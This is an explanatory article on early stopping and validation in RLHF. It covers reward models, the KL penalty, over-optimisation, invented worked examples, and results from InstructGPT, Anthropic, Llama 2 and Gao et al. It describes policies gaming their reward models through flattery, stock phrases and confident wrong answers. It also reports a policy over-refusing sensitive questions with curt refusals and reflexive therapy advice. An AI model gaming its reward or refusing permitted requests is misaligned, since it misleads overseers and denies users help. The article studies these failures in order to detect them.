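# Early stopping and validation in RLHF policy training

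## Why a rising reward can hide a worsening model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

RLHF trains a model to raise a reward score that approximates what people want. At first the answers improve as the score rises, but after a while they usually get worse even as the score keeps rising. The training score doesn't show when this happens, so developers save copies of the model during the run (checkpoints) and compare them on prompts kept out of training, which is called validation. Early stopping means ending the run, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, because a validation measure has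 stopped improving.

### The training loop

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model.

Preference data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label marking the better one. Human annotators may supply the labels, but *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) also describes datasets whose labels come from another language model or from votes on public comments.

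The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it returns a single number r for a prompt and an answer instead of more text. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. For each pair, fitting tries to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ( r(prompt, chosen answer) − r(prompt, rejected answer) )

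Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model assigns the human choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower, it is 2.13.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. A reward of zero therefore has no meaning of its own, and Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, interpret their scores only relative to one another. Because both answers in a pair share a prompt, the constant could also differ between prompts without affecting the loss. Two sets of prompts may thus have different average rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and a gap between them proves nothing. A developer can instead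 compare how far each average has moved since the start of the run.

Reinforcement learning begins once the reward model is ready. The language model being trained is now called the policy, and a frozen copy from the start of the run is the reference policy. In each round, the policy writes an answer to every prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm, in early RLHF mostly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the policy's weights so that answers which scored better than expected become more probable and the others less so. The updated policy answers the next batch. PPO removes the incentive to move too far within one round, but Rane and colleagues stress that this does not limit how far the policy drifts over many rounds. In a basic run, nobody reads the answers during training, and the reward model never changes.

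### The objective and the KL penalty

Training tries to raise this quantity:

objective = average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The average is over the training prompts and the policy's answers to them. The first term is the proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people want. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement. To estimate it, a developer samples an answer from the policy, takes the natural logarithm of its probability under the policy, subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the reference policy, and averages the result, measured in nats, over many answers. An answer that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy contributes about 3 nats. Rane and colleagues describe a standard implementation, which applies the penalty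 at every token (a word or piece of a word) and adds the reward model's score at the last token.

The number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, the reference policy. A smaller β leaves more room to raise the reward. In the exact solution to the objective, which Ivison and colleagues give, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At β = 0.5, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 7 times as likely relative to the others. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

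The reward model's mistakes enter the same exponent. If it overrates a poor answer by one point, full optimisation at β = 0.1 also multiplies that answer's odds by 22,000. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model but not in which direction, so a policy that has learned to explain things clearly can have the same KL divergence as one that has learned to flatter.

### Overfitting and over-optimisation

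A rising reward can hide two different failures, which Lambert distinguishes in *Over Optimization*. In overfitting, the policy learns habits that raise the reward only on its training prompts, so the reward rises there and falls on unseen prompts, even though the same reward model scores both. In over-optimisation, the policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward no longer tracks what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) defines this as the learned reward almost always improving while the true reward improves only for an initial period. Researchers measured this rise and fall of the true reward in 2022, using a simulated version of it.

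Overfitting and over-optimisation need different checks. Holding back some prompts and scoring the answers with the reward model will expose overfitting. It can't be relied on to expose over-optimisation, because the reward model's scores improve on the validation set as well, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 9*. However the developer divides the prompts, the same faulty reward model scores both sets, so detecting over-optimisation takes a different scorer.

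A reward model can predict human choices well and still give rising scores to a worsening policy, because it has learned from a finite set of answers. According to *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), human preferences about answers unlike those are highly uncertain and the learned scores may be wrong, and training steers the policy towards whatever scores high.

Reward can rise while answers get worse even without training. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is bad but has a quirk that earns it the top score. A single sample is then bad 1 per cent of the time, but the chance that the selected answer is bad rises to 15 per cent with n = 16 and 63 per cent with n = 100. The average reward of the selected answers also rises with n. This happens even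 on new prompts, because the reward model scores the quirk highly whether or not a prompt was used in training.

Reinforcement learning applies the same optimization pressure as best-of-n sampling, but it does so by updating the weights, and it usually moves the model further from the original. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16. Lambert notes that PPO typically reaches a much larger KL divergence.

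Papers use the two terms differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses "overfitting" to include a policy whose score rises more under the reward model used in training than under a second one fitted to other data. By the definitions above, that is closer to over-optimisation. The reward model itself can also overfit. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes how the model's loss on unseen pairs can worsen after a single pass through the data. Lambert says this is why reward models are most commonly trained for one pass.

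### The data sets to keep apart

A careful run uses five separate sets of data.

| Data set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reward-model training pairs | Fitting the reward model |
| Reward-model test pairs | Checking how often the reward model agrees with choices it was not fitted to |
| Policy training prompts | Eliciting the answers that reinforcement learning scores and learns from |
| Validation prompts | Comparing checkpoints and deciding when to stop |
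| Test prompts | Measuring, once, the quality of the checkpoint kept |

Overlap between training and evaluation data can hide overfitting in both the reward model and the policy. If test pairs leak into the reward model's training pairs, its accuracy looks better than it is, and nobody can tell when it has begun to memorise. If the policy is validated on the same prompts it was trained on, the validation reward is just the training reward and can't reveal overfitting.

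Using the same prompts to choose a checkpoint and to report its score inflates the score, because the checkpoint that measures highest has probably benefited from chance. Suppose five checkpoints each have a true score of 60 per cent, and each is measured on its own random draw of 200 prompts. The highest of the five measurements will average about 64 per cent, so a developer who reports it will overstate the score by about 4 points on average. If all five are measured on the same 200 prompts, their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller, but some of it remains. Measuring the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of prompts, used only once, removes it.

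Practitioners are least careful about keeping the reward model's prompts separate from the policy's. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, set the pattern for much later work, and Lambert observes that its paper does not document whether the 31,000 policy-training prompts had already been used in other stages. According to Ivison and colleagues, most work either reuses the reward model's prompts or draws on a generic pool of expected user queries. Rane and colleagues took both their preference pairs and their policy prompts from one public data set, did not document the overlap, and warn that it may have inflated their training scores.

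Reusing the reward model's training prompts for policy training has some merit, because a reward model is more reliable on prompts like those it was trained on. Ivison and colleagues suspect that weaker reward models generalise poorly beyond such prompts. A sensible compromise is to draw both sets from the same kinds of request but keep the individual prompts distinct. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) uses such a split, with 33,135 samples from one collection for the reward model, another 8,284 for policy training, and 1,329 for testing. This design suits a study of how optimisation behaves, but it has no validation set, so a developer choosing a checkpoint would need to set more prompts aside.

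Some recent reinforcement learning work on code and software agents separates validation from test data more clearly. *DHRCL* (2026), which studies models that write programs, uses the validation split for early stopping and logging reward curves, never for updates or final results. *Harness-R1* (2026) follows the same rule, with about 100 validation tasks per benchmark. Neither project is about human preferences, but the same rule applies to RLHF.

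Separate training and evaluation files can still share prompts. *FBS* (2026) standardized spacing, punctuation and capitalization, then searched for exact matches between the PPO prompts and the evaluation prompts, and found none. This check would miss a reworded question, so the result rules out only word-for-word copies.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe three runs that have the same training reward and KL divergence at each of five checkpoints and differ only in their results on validation prompts. Rewards are changes since the start of each run.

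The judge is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or call a tie. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the checkpoint's answer beats a fixed answer from the reference policy. A tie counts as half a win, so a policy that has learned nothing scores 50 per cent.

| Step | KL (nats) | Training reward | Healthy run: validation reward | Healthy run: win rate | Overfitted run: validation reward | Overfitted run: win rate | Over-optimised run: validation reward | Over-optimised run: win rate |
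|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 55% | 0.6 | 55% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 400 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 61% | 1.0 | 60% | 1.1 | 61% |
| 600 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 65% | 1.1 | 61% | 1.4 | 63% |
| 800 | 15 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 68% | 0.9 | 57% | 1.7 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 69% | 0.7 | 52% | 1.9 | 49% |

To a developer who watches only the training reward, all three runs look identical and successful. The penalised objective is no more help, because with β = 0.02 it rises at every checkpoint in all three runs, from 0.56 to 1.00, 1.32, 1.50 and finally 1.52.

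In the healthy run, every measure improves, though the gains are shrinking by the end. In the overfitted run, the validation reward peaks at step 600, then falls along with the win rate. In the over-optimised run, the validation reward is slightly higher than in the healthy run at the last two checkpoints. Only the win rate shows that the over-optimised model's answers have been getting worse since step 600, and by step 1,000 the judge marginally prefers the starting model.

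| Rule for keeping a checkpoint | Healthy run | Overfitted run | Over-optimised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training reward | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Highest validation reward | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Highest win rate | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Last checkpoint below 10 nats of KL | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Choosing by validation reward loses no win rate in the first two runs but loses 14 points in the third. KL divergence has no best value, so developers can use it to pick a checkpoint only by setting a limit beforehand. A limit of 10 nats happens to stop both bad runs at the right place, but it lowers the healthy run's win rate by 4 points.

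The example ignores noise and assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct, though real judges are often wrong. On 200 validation prompts, a win rate of 63 per cent has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A real developer therefore could not say with any confidence that step 600 of the over-optimised run was better than step 400, but the fall to 49 per cent would be clear.

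## 2019 to 2022: human ratings and second reward models as the first checks

The worked example assumed that the judge was always correct. In the first years of RLHF the judges were people, though language models took over much of the work from 2023. Teams trained a policy, paid people to compare its answers with other answers, and used the ratings to tell whether training had continued too long. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tried a cheaper check that used a second reward model, trained on comparisons that had not been used to train the first.

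### People rate the policies

OpenAI began with narrow writing tasks. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), traces its method to 2019 work on continuing a text in a given style and 2020 work on summarisation. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes the 2020 method, which already applied the RLHF training loop to summaries.

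To find out how far optimisation could go, the summarisation team trained several policies against one early version of its reward model, allowing each to move a different distance from the starting model. People then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

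That peak was specific to one reward model, so a team that refits the model has to find the new peak with new ratings, which are expensive. If two checkpoints have true win rates of 55 and 60 per cent, telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 800 comparisons per checkpoint, so five checkpoints take about 4,000. More raters can't remove all the uncertainty, because people disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, and they cite the same figure for researchers comparing summaries in the 2020 project.

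### InstructGPT: a reward model before reinforcement learning, people after it

Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model to choose a checkpoint of a model that had not been trained against it. InstructGPT's first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to imitate answers written by labelers. The usual validation measure is the loss on unseen examples, which measures how badly the model predicts them. That loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, when training would normally stop. The team trained for 16 passes because longer training raised both the reward model's scores and the human ratings, and it kept the checkpoint with the best reward score on the validation prompts.

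It applied the same rule to two comparison models trained on FLAN and T0, public collections of language tasks. For the FLAN model, the reward score on validation prompts levelled off after about 400,000 examples, and the highest-scoring checkpoint came at 896,000.

A reward model can validate supervised training because that training does not push the model towards high reward scores. If the score rises, the answers have most likely improved. Reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the score, so that stage needs a separate source of evidence.

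InstructGPT's reinforcement learning runs all lasted for 256,000 answers, or about eight passes over 31,000 prompts. The team varied β, the strength of the KL penalty, and had people rate the resulting policies. Ratings were poor at β values of 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The main runs used 0.02.

The exact solution to the objective helps explain the upper end of this range. At β = 2, one extra point of reward makes an answer only 1.6 times as likely relative to the others, so the policy stays close to its starting point. At β = 0.02, the factor is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. No real run gets near that solution, so the length of the run also limits how far the policy moves at this setting. A β that works for a run of 256,000 answers may therefore be too small for one several times as long.

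InstructGPT's data splits also made its human ratings more informative. The team split prompts by customer, so no customer with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test sets. A random split could have put one version of a customer's request in the training set and another in the test set. The team also hired a separate group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did, which is evidence that the policy had not merely learned the preferences of the labelers who produced its training data.

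### Anthropic splits the preference data

Anthropic's researchers regarded human comparison of saved policies as the rigorous test, but a slow and expensive one. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they therefore borrowed the train/test split from supervised learning. They divided their human comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate preference model, their name for a reward model, to each. They trained the policy against only the "train" preference model and periodically scored its answers with the "test" preference model, whose data had not been used to train either the policy or the "train" model.

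They needed a check like this because the objective barely constrained the policy. Their β was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. They thought it might be completely unnecessary.

To put the two scores on a common scale, they scored several thousand held-out samples with each preference model and subtracted that model's average from all its scores.

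With preference models of 52 billion parameters, the two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model did. The researchers found the same pattern in every run and concluded that a policy can exploit a preference model more easily at higher rewards.

They also plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence and found a nearly straight line during the early part of training. Their explanation starts from a small change of size δ in the policy. KL divergence is zero at the starting point and cannot be negative, so it grows in proportion to δ². Reward grows in proportion to δ, because nobody has yet optimised the starting policy for it and some small changes will raise it. Hence

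gain in reward ∝ √KL

On this line, moving from 1 to 4 nats raises the training score as much as moving from 4 to 9. The rule describes that score, not the quality of the answers, so a policy can stay on the line while it exploits its reward model.

#### The effect of model size

The researchers trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each with test models of the same seven sizes, for 49 combinations. They did this once with every policy trained against the 52-billion-parameter preference model, and once with each policy trained against a preference model of its own size.

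Larger preference models were more robust training targets. Policies trained against small ones eventually did poorly when the largest model scored them. At 200,000 training samples, larger test models also separated good policies from bad ones more sharply, so a small validator may miss a difference that a large one would show. The small policies complicate the comparison because 52-billion-parameter models had written almost all the answers in the preference data. Answers from much smaller policies looked unlike anything the preference models had learned from, and some of the smaller policies' training runs became unstable and ended early.

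The figure of 150,000 samples doesn't apply to other runs because it depends on the learning rate, the amount of preference data and the size of both models. These experiments also capped each answer at 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, while the team's other runs allowed 128. The cap left the policy little room to raise its score by writing longer answers, so the experiments could not have shown much of that failure.

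Splitting the data has a cost as well, since each preference model learns from half as many comparisons. For their helpfulness data, the researchers fitted this formula, in which P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

If the logarithm is natural, halving D lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. The loss is modest, but the policy trains against the weaker model.

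### What the two halves share

The split works because the errors caused by too little data differ between the halves. Suppose a stock phrase appears in three pairs in the train half and, by chance, is in the better answer each time. The train model learns to reward the phrase. In the test half, the phrase is as likely to be in the worse answer, so the test model does not learn to favour it. When the policy begins to repeat the phrase, only the train score rises.

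A bias in the labels themselves appears in both halves. If the annotators tend to prefer confident answers whether or not they are right, both preference models learn to reward confidence. The policy's gain since the start of the run then divides up as follows:

train score gain = change in quality + gain from shared bias + gain from train-half errors

test score gain = change in quality + gain from shared bias

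The policy is never exposed to the test half's errors, so it cannot learn to exploit them, and they drop out. Subtracting one line from the other leaves only the gain from errors in the train half. Two hypothetical runs show what this subtraction conceals.

| | Change in quality | Gain from shared bias | Gain from train-half errors | Train score gain | Test score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
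| Run B | −0.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |

The two scores are the same in both runs, but the answers have improved in run A and worsened in run B. A gap between the scores is good evidence that the policy is exploiting its reward model, but not that the answers have got worse. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence that the policy is not exploiting its reward model. Anthropic's researchers called their experiments inconclusive because the two preference models might fail in correlated ways.

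The preference models trained on the two halves shared earlier training data as well as annotators. Anthropic trained every preference model in three stages, first on ordinary text, then on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on the human comparisons. The researchers split only the human comparisons, so both models could learn the same things from Reddit votes in the second stage.

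At an earlier stage of the same project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for instance telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers traced this to how they had collected comparisons about harmful requests. Annotators had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data taught the preference model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful refusal. A curt "I can't answer that" was enough for a very good score. A random split could not have exposed this fault, because both halves of the data would contain few thoughtful refusals.

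The researchers diagnosed the problem without a second reward model. They scored the policy's answers to held-out helpfulness prompts and harmful requests separately, then compared each set of scores with those of the answers in the preference data. On helpfulness prompts, the policy's scores were within the usual range. On harmful requests, they were in the upper tail, where the preference model had little data. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this difference. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness, and they partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

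Splitting the data by annotator would expose some of the biases that a random split leaves in both halves. Ouyang and colleagues did this for reward models, though not for policies. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 per cent on labelers in the training groups and 69.6 per cent on those held out. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences shared by all the groups. Those would include any shared biases, which splitting by annotator cannot reveal either.

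### Checking the preference model against people

Anthropic's researchers also ran the slower test. Crowdworkers held conversations in which two saved policies each replied at every turn, and the worker chose one reply before continuing. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A one-point difference in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or a 73 per cent chance of winning, so they could convert the preference model's scores into predicted Elo ratings and compare them with the actual ones.

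The policies did improve during training, according to the crowdworkers, but by significantly less than the preference model had predicted. To find out why, the researchers calculated the Elo scores in four ways:

| Whose assessment | Answers assessed |
|---|---|
| Preference model's average score | Replies to held-out prompts |
| Preference model's average score | The crowdworkers' conversations |
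| Preference model's choices between replies | The crowdworkers' conversations |
| Crowdworkers' choices between replies | The crowdworkers' conversations |

Switching from held-out prompts to the crowdworkers' own conversations removed a significant part of the discrepancy. Using the preference model's choices instead of its average scores made little difference. The rest of the discrepancy came from differences between the preference model's judgments and people's judgments of the same conversations.

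The prompts mattered so much because the team had built the held-out ones from conversations that other models had conducted, and the policy wrote only the last reply. With a crowdworker, the policy had to continue a conversation that it had helped to write. A second preference model, even a better one, would not have fixed this mismatch, because it would have scored replies to the same held-out prompts, which were unlike the ones users would send.

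To correct the preference model's errors, the team collected more data where the model was weakest. It deployed its best policies, gathered new comparisons of their answers roughly every week, and trained new preference models and policies on the enlarged data. Good answers were harder to tell apart from each other than from mediocre ones. The final preference model matched the human choice 74 per cent of the time among answers from the earliest models, but only 67 per cent among answers from the newest.

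### Second reward models fitted to other data

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive rounds of RLHF for Meta's chat model. To save money and time, the team first compared candidate models in each round by the scores from its latest reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. This risked choosing the model that had best exploited the reward, so the team also used a more general reward model trained on a range of open-source preference data sets. This model shared fewer errors with the other two.

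Such data come from different annotators, working with different instructions and prompts. A quirk of Meta's own annotators would affect the training reward but would appear in the general one only by coincidence. In the terms of the table above, the external model makes part of the shared bias visible as a gap.

The gap between the two models' scores is also harder to interpret when the second model is trained on public data. Anthropic trained its two preference models on samples of the same judgements, so a lasting difference between their scores suggested that the policy was exploiting the reward model. If a model trained on public data stops giving the policy higher scores, the policy may be over-optimised, but the public annotators may have wanted something else, such as shorter answers or fewer refusals, or the model may be inaccurate on these prompts. A developer who sees the scores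 diverge still needs people to read a sample of the answers.

Meta's team saw no such divergence, and suggested that updating the models in each round might be helping to prevent it. This is plausible because fresh comparisons correct the reward model on the kind of answer the policy now writes, and Anthropic had updated its models for the same reason. However, the two reward models would also agree if the public data shared Meta's biases. The team had another reason not to rely on its own scores, since Llama 2 beat OpenAI's ChatGPT by a wider margin when Meta's reward model was the judge than when GPT-4 was. Even so, the final version won more than 60 per cent of the comparisons that GPT-4 judged.

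Reward scores on validation prompts remain a standard way to track a run. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) plots them for several PPO runs at Meta. The paper presents a new kind of reward model, which Nikulkov calls temporally coherent. An ordinary reward model learns to score only complete answers, and its output partway through an answer is mostly noise. Nikulkov adds two terms to the training loss so that the output after each token approximates the expected score of the finished answer.

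He fitted his reward models to a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, using 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing. He took the prompts for reinforcement learning from a different collection, which separates the reward model's prompts from the policy's more cleanly than InstructGPT or Anthropic did.

The smaller part of that split, about 8,000 pairs, is a test set for the reward model, on which the largest temporally coherent model scored 93.6 per cent. Unlike Anthropic's equal halves, the split does not produce a second reward model to score the policy. High accuracy on the test pairs also does not rule out over-optimisation, because none of them contains an answer from the optimised policy.

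The same project does suggest an inexpensive way to add a second check. Nikulkov trained reward models on the same pairs from two language model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. A developer could train a policy against the Qwen-based reward model and validate it with the Llama-based one. A drop in the second score would reveal errors that come from the first model's pretraining, which both reward models shared in Anthropic's split. The Qwen and Llama models would still share every bias in the 80,000 pairs, so a thorough check would also change the preference data, as Meta did for Llama 2.

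Temporally coherent scores could also help a developer see why two reward models disagree. In one of Nikulkov's examples, a language model asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers writes 10 where it should write 8. The coherent reward model's score falls sharply at that token and partly recovers as the later numbers prove correct, while an ordinary reward model's score fluctuates throughout. With two coherent reward models, a developer could find the sentence where their scores diverge and have a person judge that sentence instead of the whole answer.

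## 2022: locating the peak with a simulated true reward

Human raters may need hundreds of comparisons to tell two checkpoints apart, so a team can rate only a few checkpoints in a run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated its scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. They could then measure a policy's "true" quality as often as they liked.

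### The simulated annotator

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward model, whose score is the gold reward. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The team held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to test the smaller models.

They fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the other 90,000. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time, using PPO or best-of-n sampling. Both the proxy and the gold model scored the results, but the optimisation used only the proxy's scores. The prompts came from the InstructGPT setting. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

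The team shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gain of 1 in gold score is therefore one standard deviation.

The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The team then changed one part of the setup at a time.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect on the gold reward |
|---|---|---|
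| Proxy size, 3 million to 3 billion | 1.2-billion policy, 90,000 comparisons | Larger proxies gave a higher peak and a weaker decline |
| Number of comparisons | 12-million proxy | More data gave higher scores, but proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance |
| Policy size, 1.2 or 6 billion | 12-million proxy | The larger policy gained less from its higher start, and peaked at almost the same KL |
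| Strength of the KL penalty | 1.2-billion policy and proxy | No measurable change at a given KL |

Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better score. A better reward model therefore allows more optimisation before the peak. A larger policy may not, though this is tentative because the team tried only two policy sizes.

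### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas described the gold gain R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural. α and β are constants fitted to the measured gold scores, with different values for the two methods, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains from optimisation, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. In the PPO runs, a single α fitted every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew.

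The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of a run, but the alternatives the team tried fitted the data worse, extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

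Each peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β)

and the gain there is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

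Substituting this into the formula gives a peak gain of βd, where d is the distance at the peak. The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β, which is at e ≈ 2.72 times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d = e^1.5 = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It falls back to zero at d = e^2.5 = 12.2, or about 148 nats.

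| KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

The curve is fairly flat at the top, so a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly. A run that stops at c times the peak distance keeps a fraction c(1 − log c) of the peak gain, whatever α and β are. Stopping at half the peak's KL keeps 95 per cent of the gain, and stopping at double keeps 92 per cent. Stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL keeps 85 per cent, but stopping at four times keeps only 61 per cent. Under this formula, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

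Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in the PPO runs grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the peak in the example came at step 1,000, then according to the formula the policy would be no better than its starting point by about step 2,700.

These distances do not carry over from one method to another. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it, so a limit in nats taken from a best-of-n experiment would stop a PPO run much too early. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behaviour greatly. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

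### Why a real run does not give α and β

Both constants describe the gold reward, but a real run records only the KL divergence and the proxy reward. In the simulation, the proxy reward kept rising roughly linearly with d at high KL, even after the gold reward had peaked. The team could not find a formula that fit the proxy reward satisfactorily. Two runs with almost the same proxy curve could therefore have different values of β and different peaks.

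A developer can't reuse the paper's constants either, because they depend on the size of the proxy, its data and the optimisation method. Small errors in the constants can shift the predicted peak considerably, since α/β appears in an exponent. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41, and raising it to 0.45 moves the peak to about 12.

A trusted scorer, such as a panel of people, would supply the missing measurements. In principle, scores from two early checkpoints are enough to predict the peak. In the example, the true gains are 1.45 at 4 nats and 1.68 at 9 nats, and solving for the constants gives the correct peak of 20 nats. But if the second measurement is too high by 0.1, the predicted peak moves to 51 nats. An error of that size is common when the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the developer averages over 100 answers. The prediction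 becomes reliable only with many more ratings or with checkpoints close to the peak or beyond it, and by then the developer can just keep the checkpoint with the highest rating.

The amount of preference data offers another, much looser, guide. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the simulation with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n could reach with each proxy, for n up to 8,192. The peak gain closely followed

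peak gain = a + b√(log M)

where a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, against 80 per cent for growth with √M and 57 per cent for growth with M. Growth with log M explained 99.0 per cent, so for that proxy the square root is hard to confirm.

Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m), which grows very slowly. The KL divergence limits how selective the policy can be, and the comparisons limit how many answers the reward model can tell apart. If p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed

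σ√(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once the KL divergence passes roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL allowance grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats.

That number doesn't carry over to a PPO run, because the experiments covered best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, not policy training, and PPO needs far more KL for the same gain. In practice, p is also unknown. The slow growth is more useful because it suggests that a larger preference data set delays the peak but doesn't remove the need to look for it.

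### A KL penalty compared with early stopping

A KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence, and the curves overlapped. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL divergence, but a policy at that divergence had about the same gold reward whether a penalty had held it there or the run had just reached that point. In this experiment, the penalty therefore affected the gold reward much as early stopping would.

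At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but no higher gold scores. A developer who compared the runs by reward-model score would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had produced better answers.

That difference also means that the policies were not the same. A commenter raised this point under leogao's *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum post about the paper. The first reply was a guess that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that the extra steps somehow exploit the proxy. According to a second reply, the equivalence was based on the gold curves overlapping, and the team was less confident in it than in the paper's other results because it was sensitive to the training settings.

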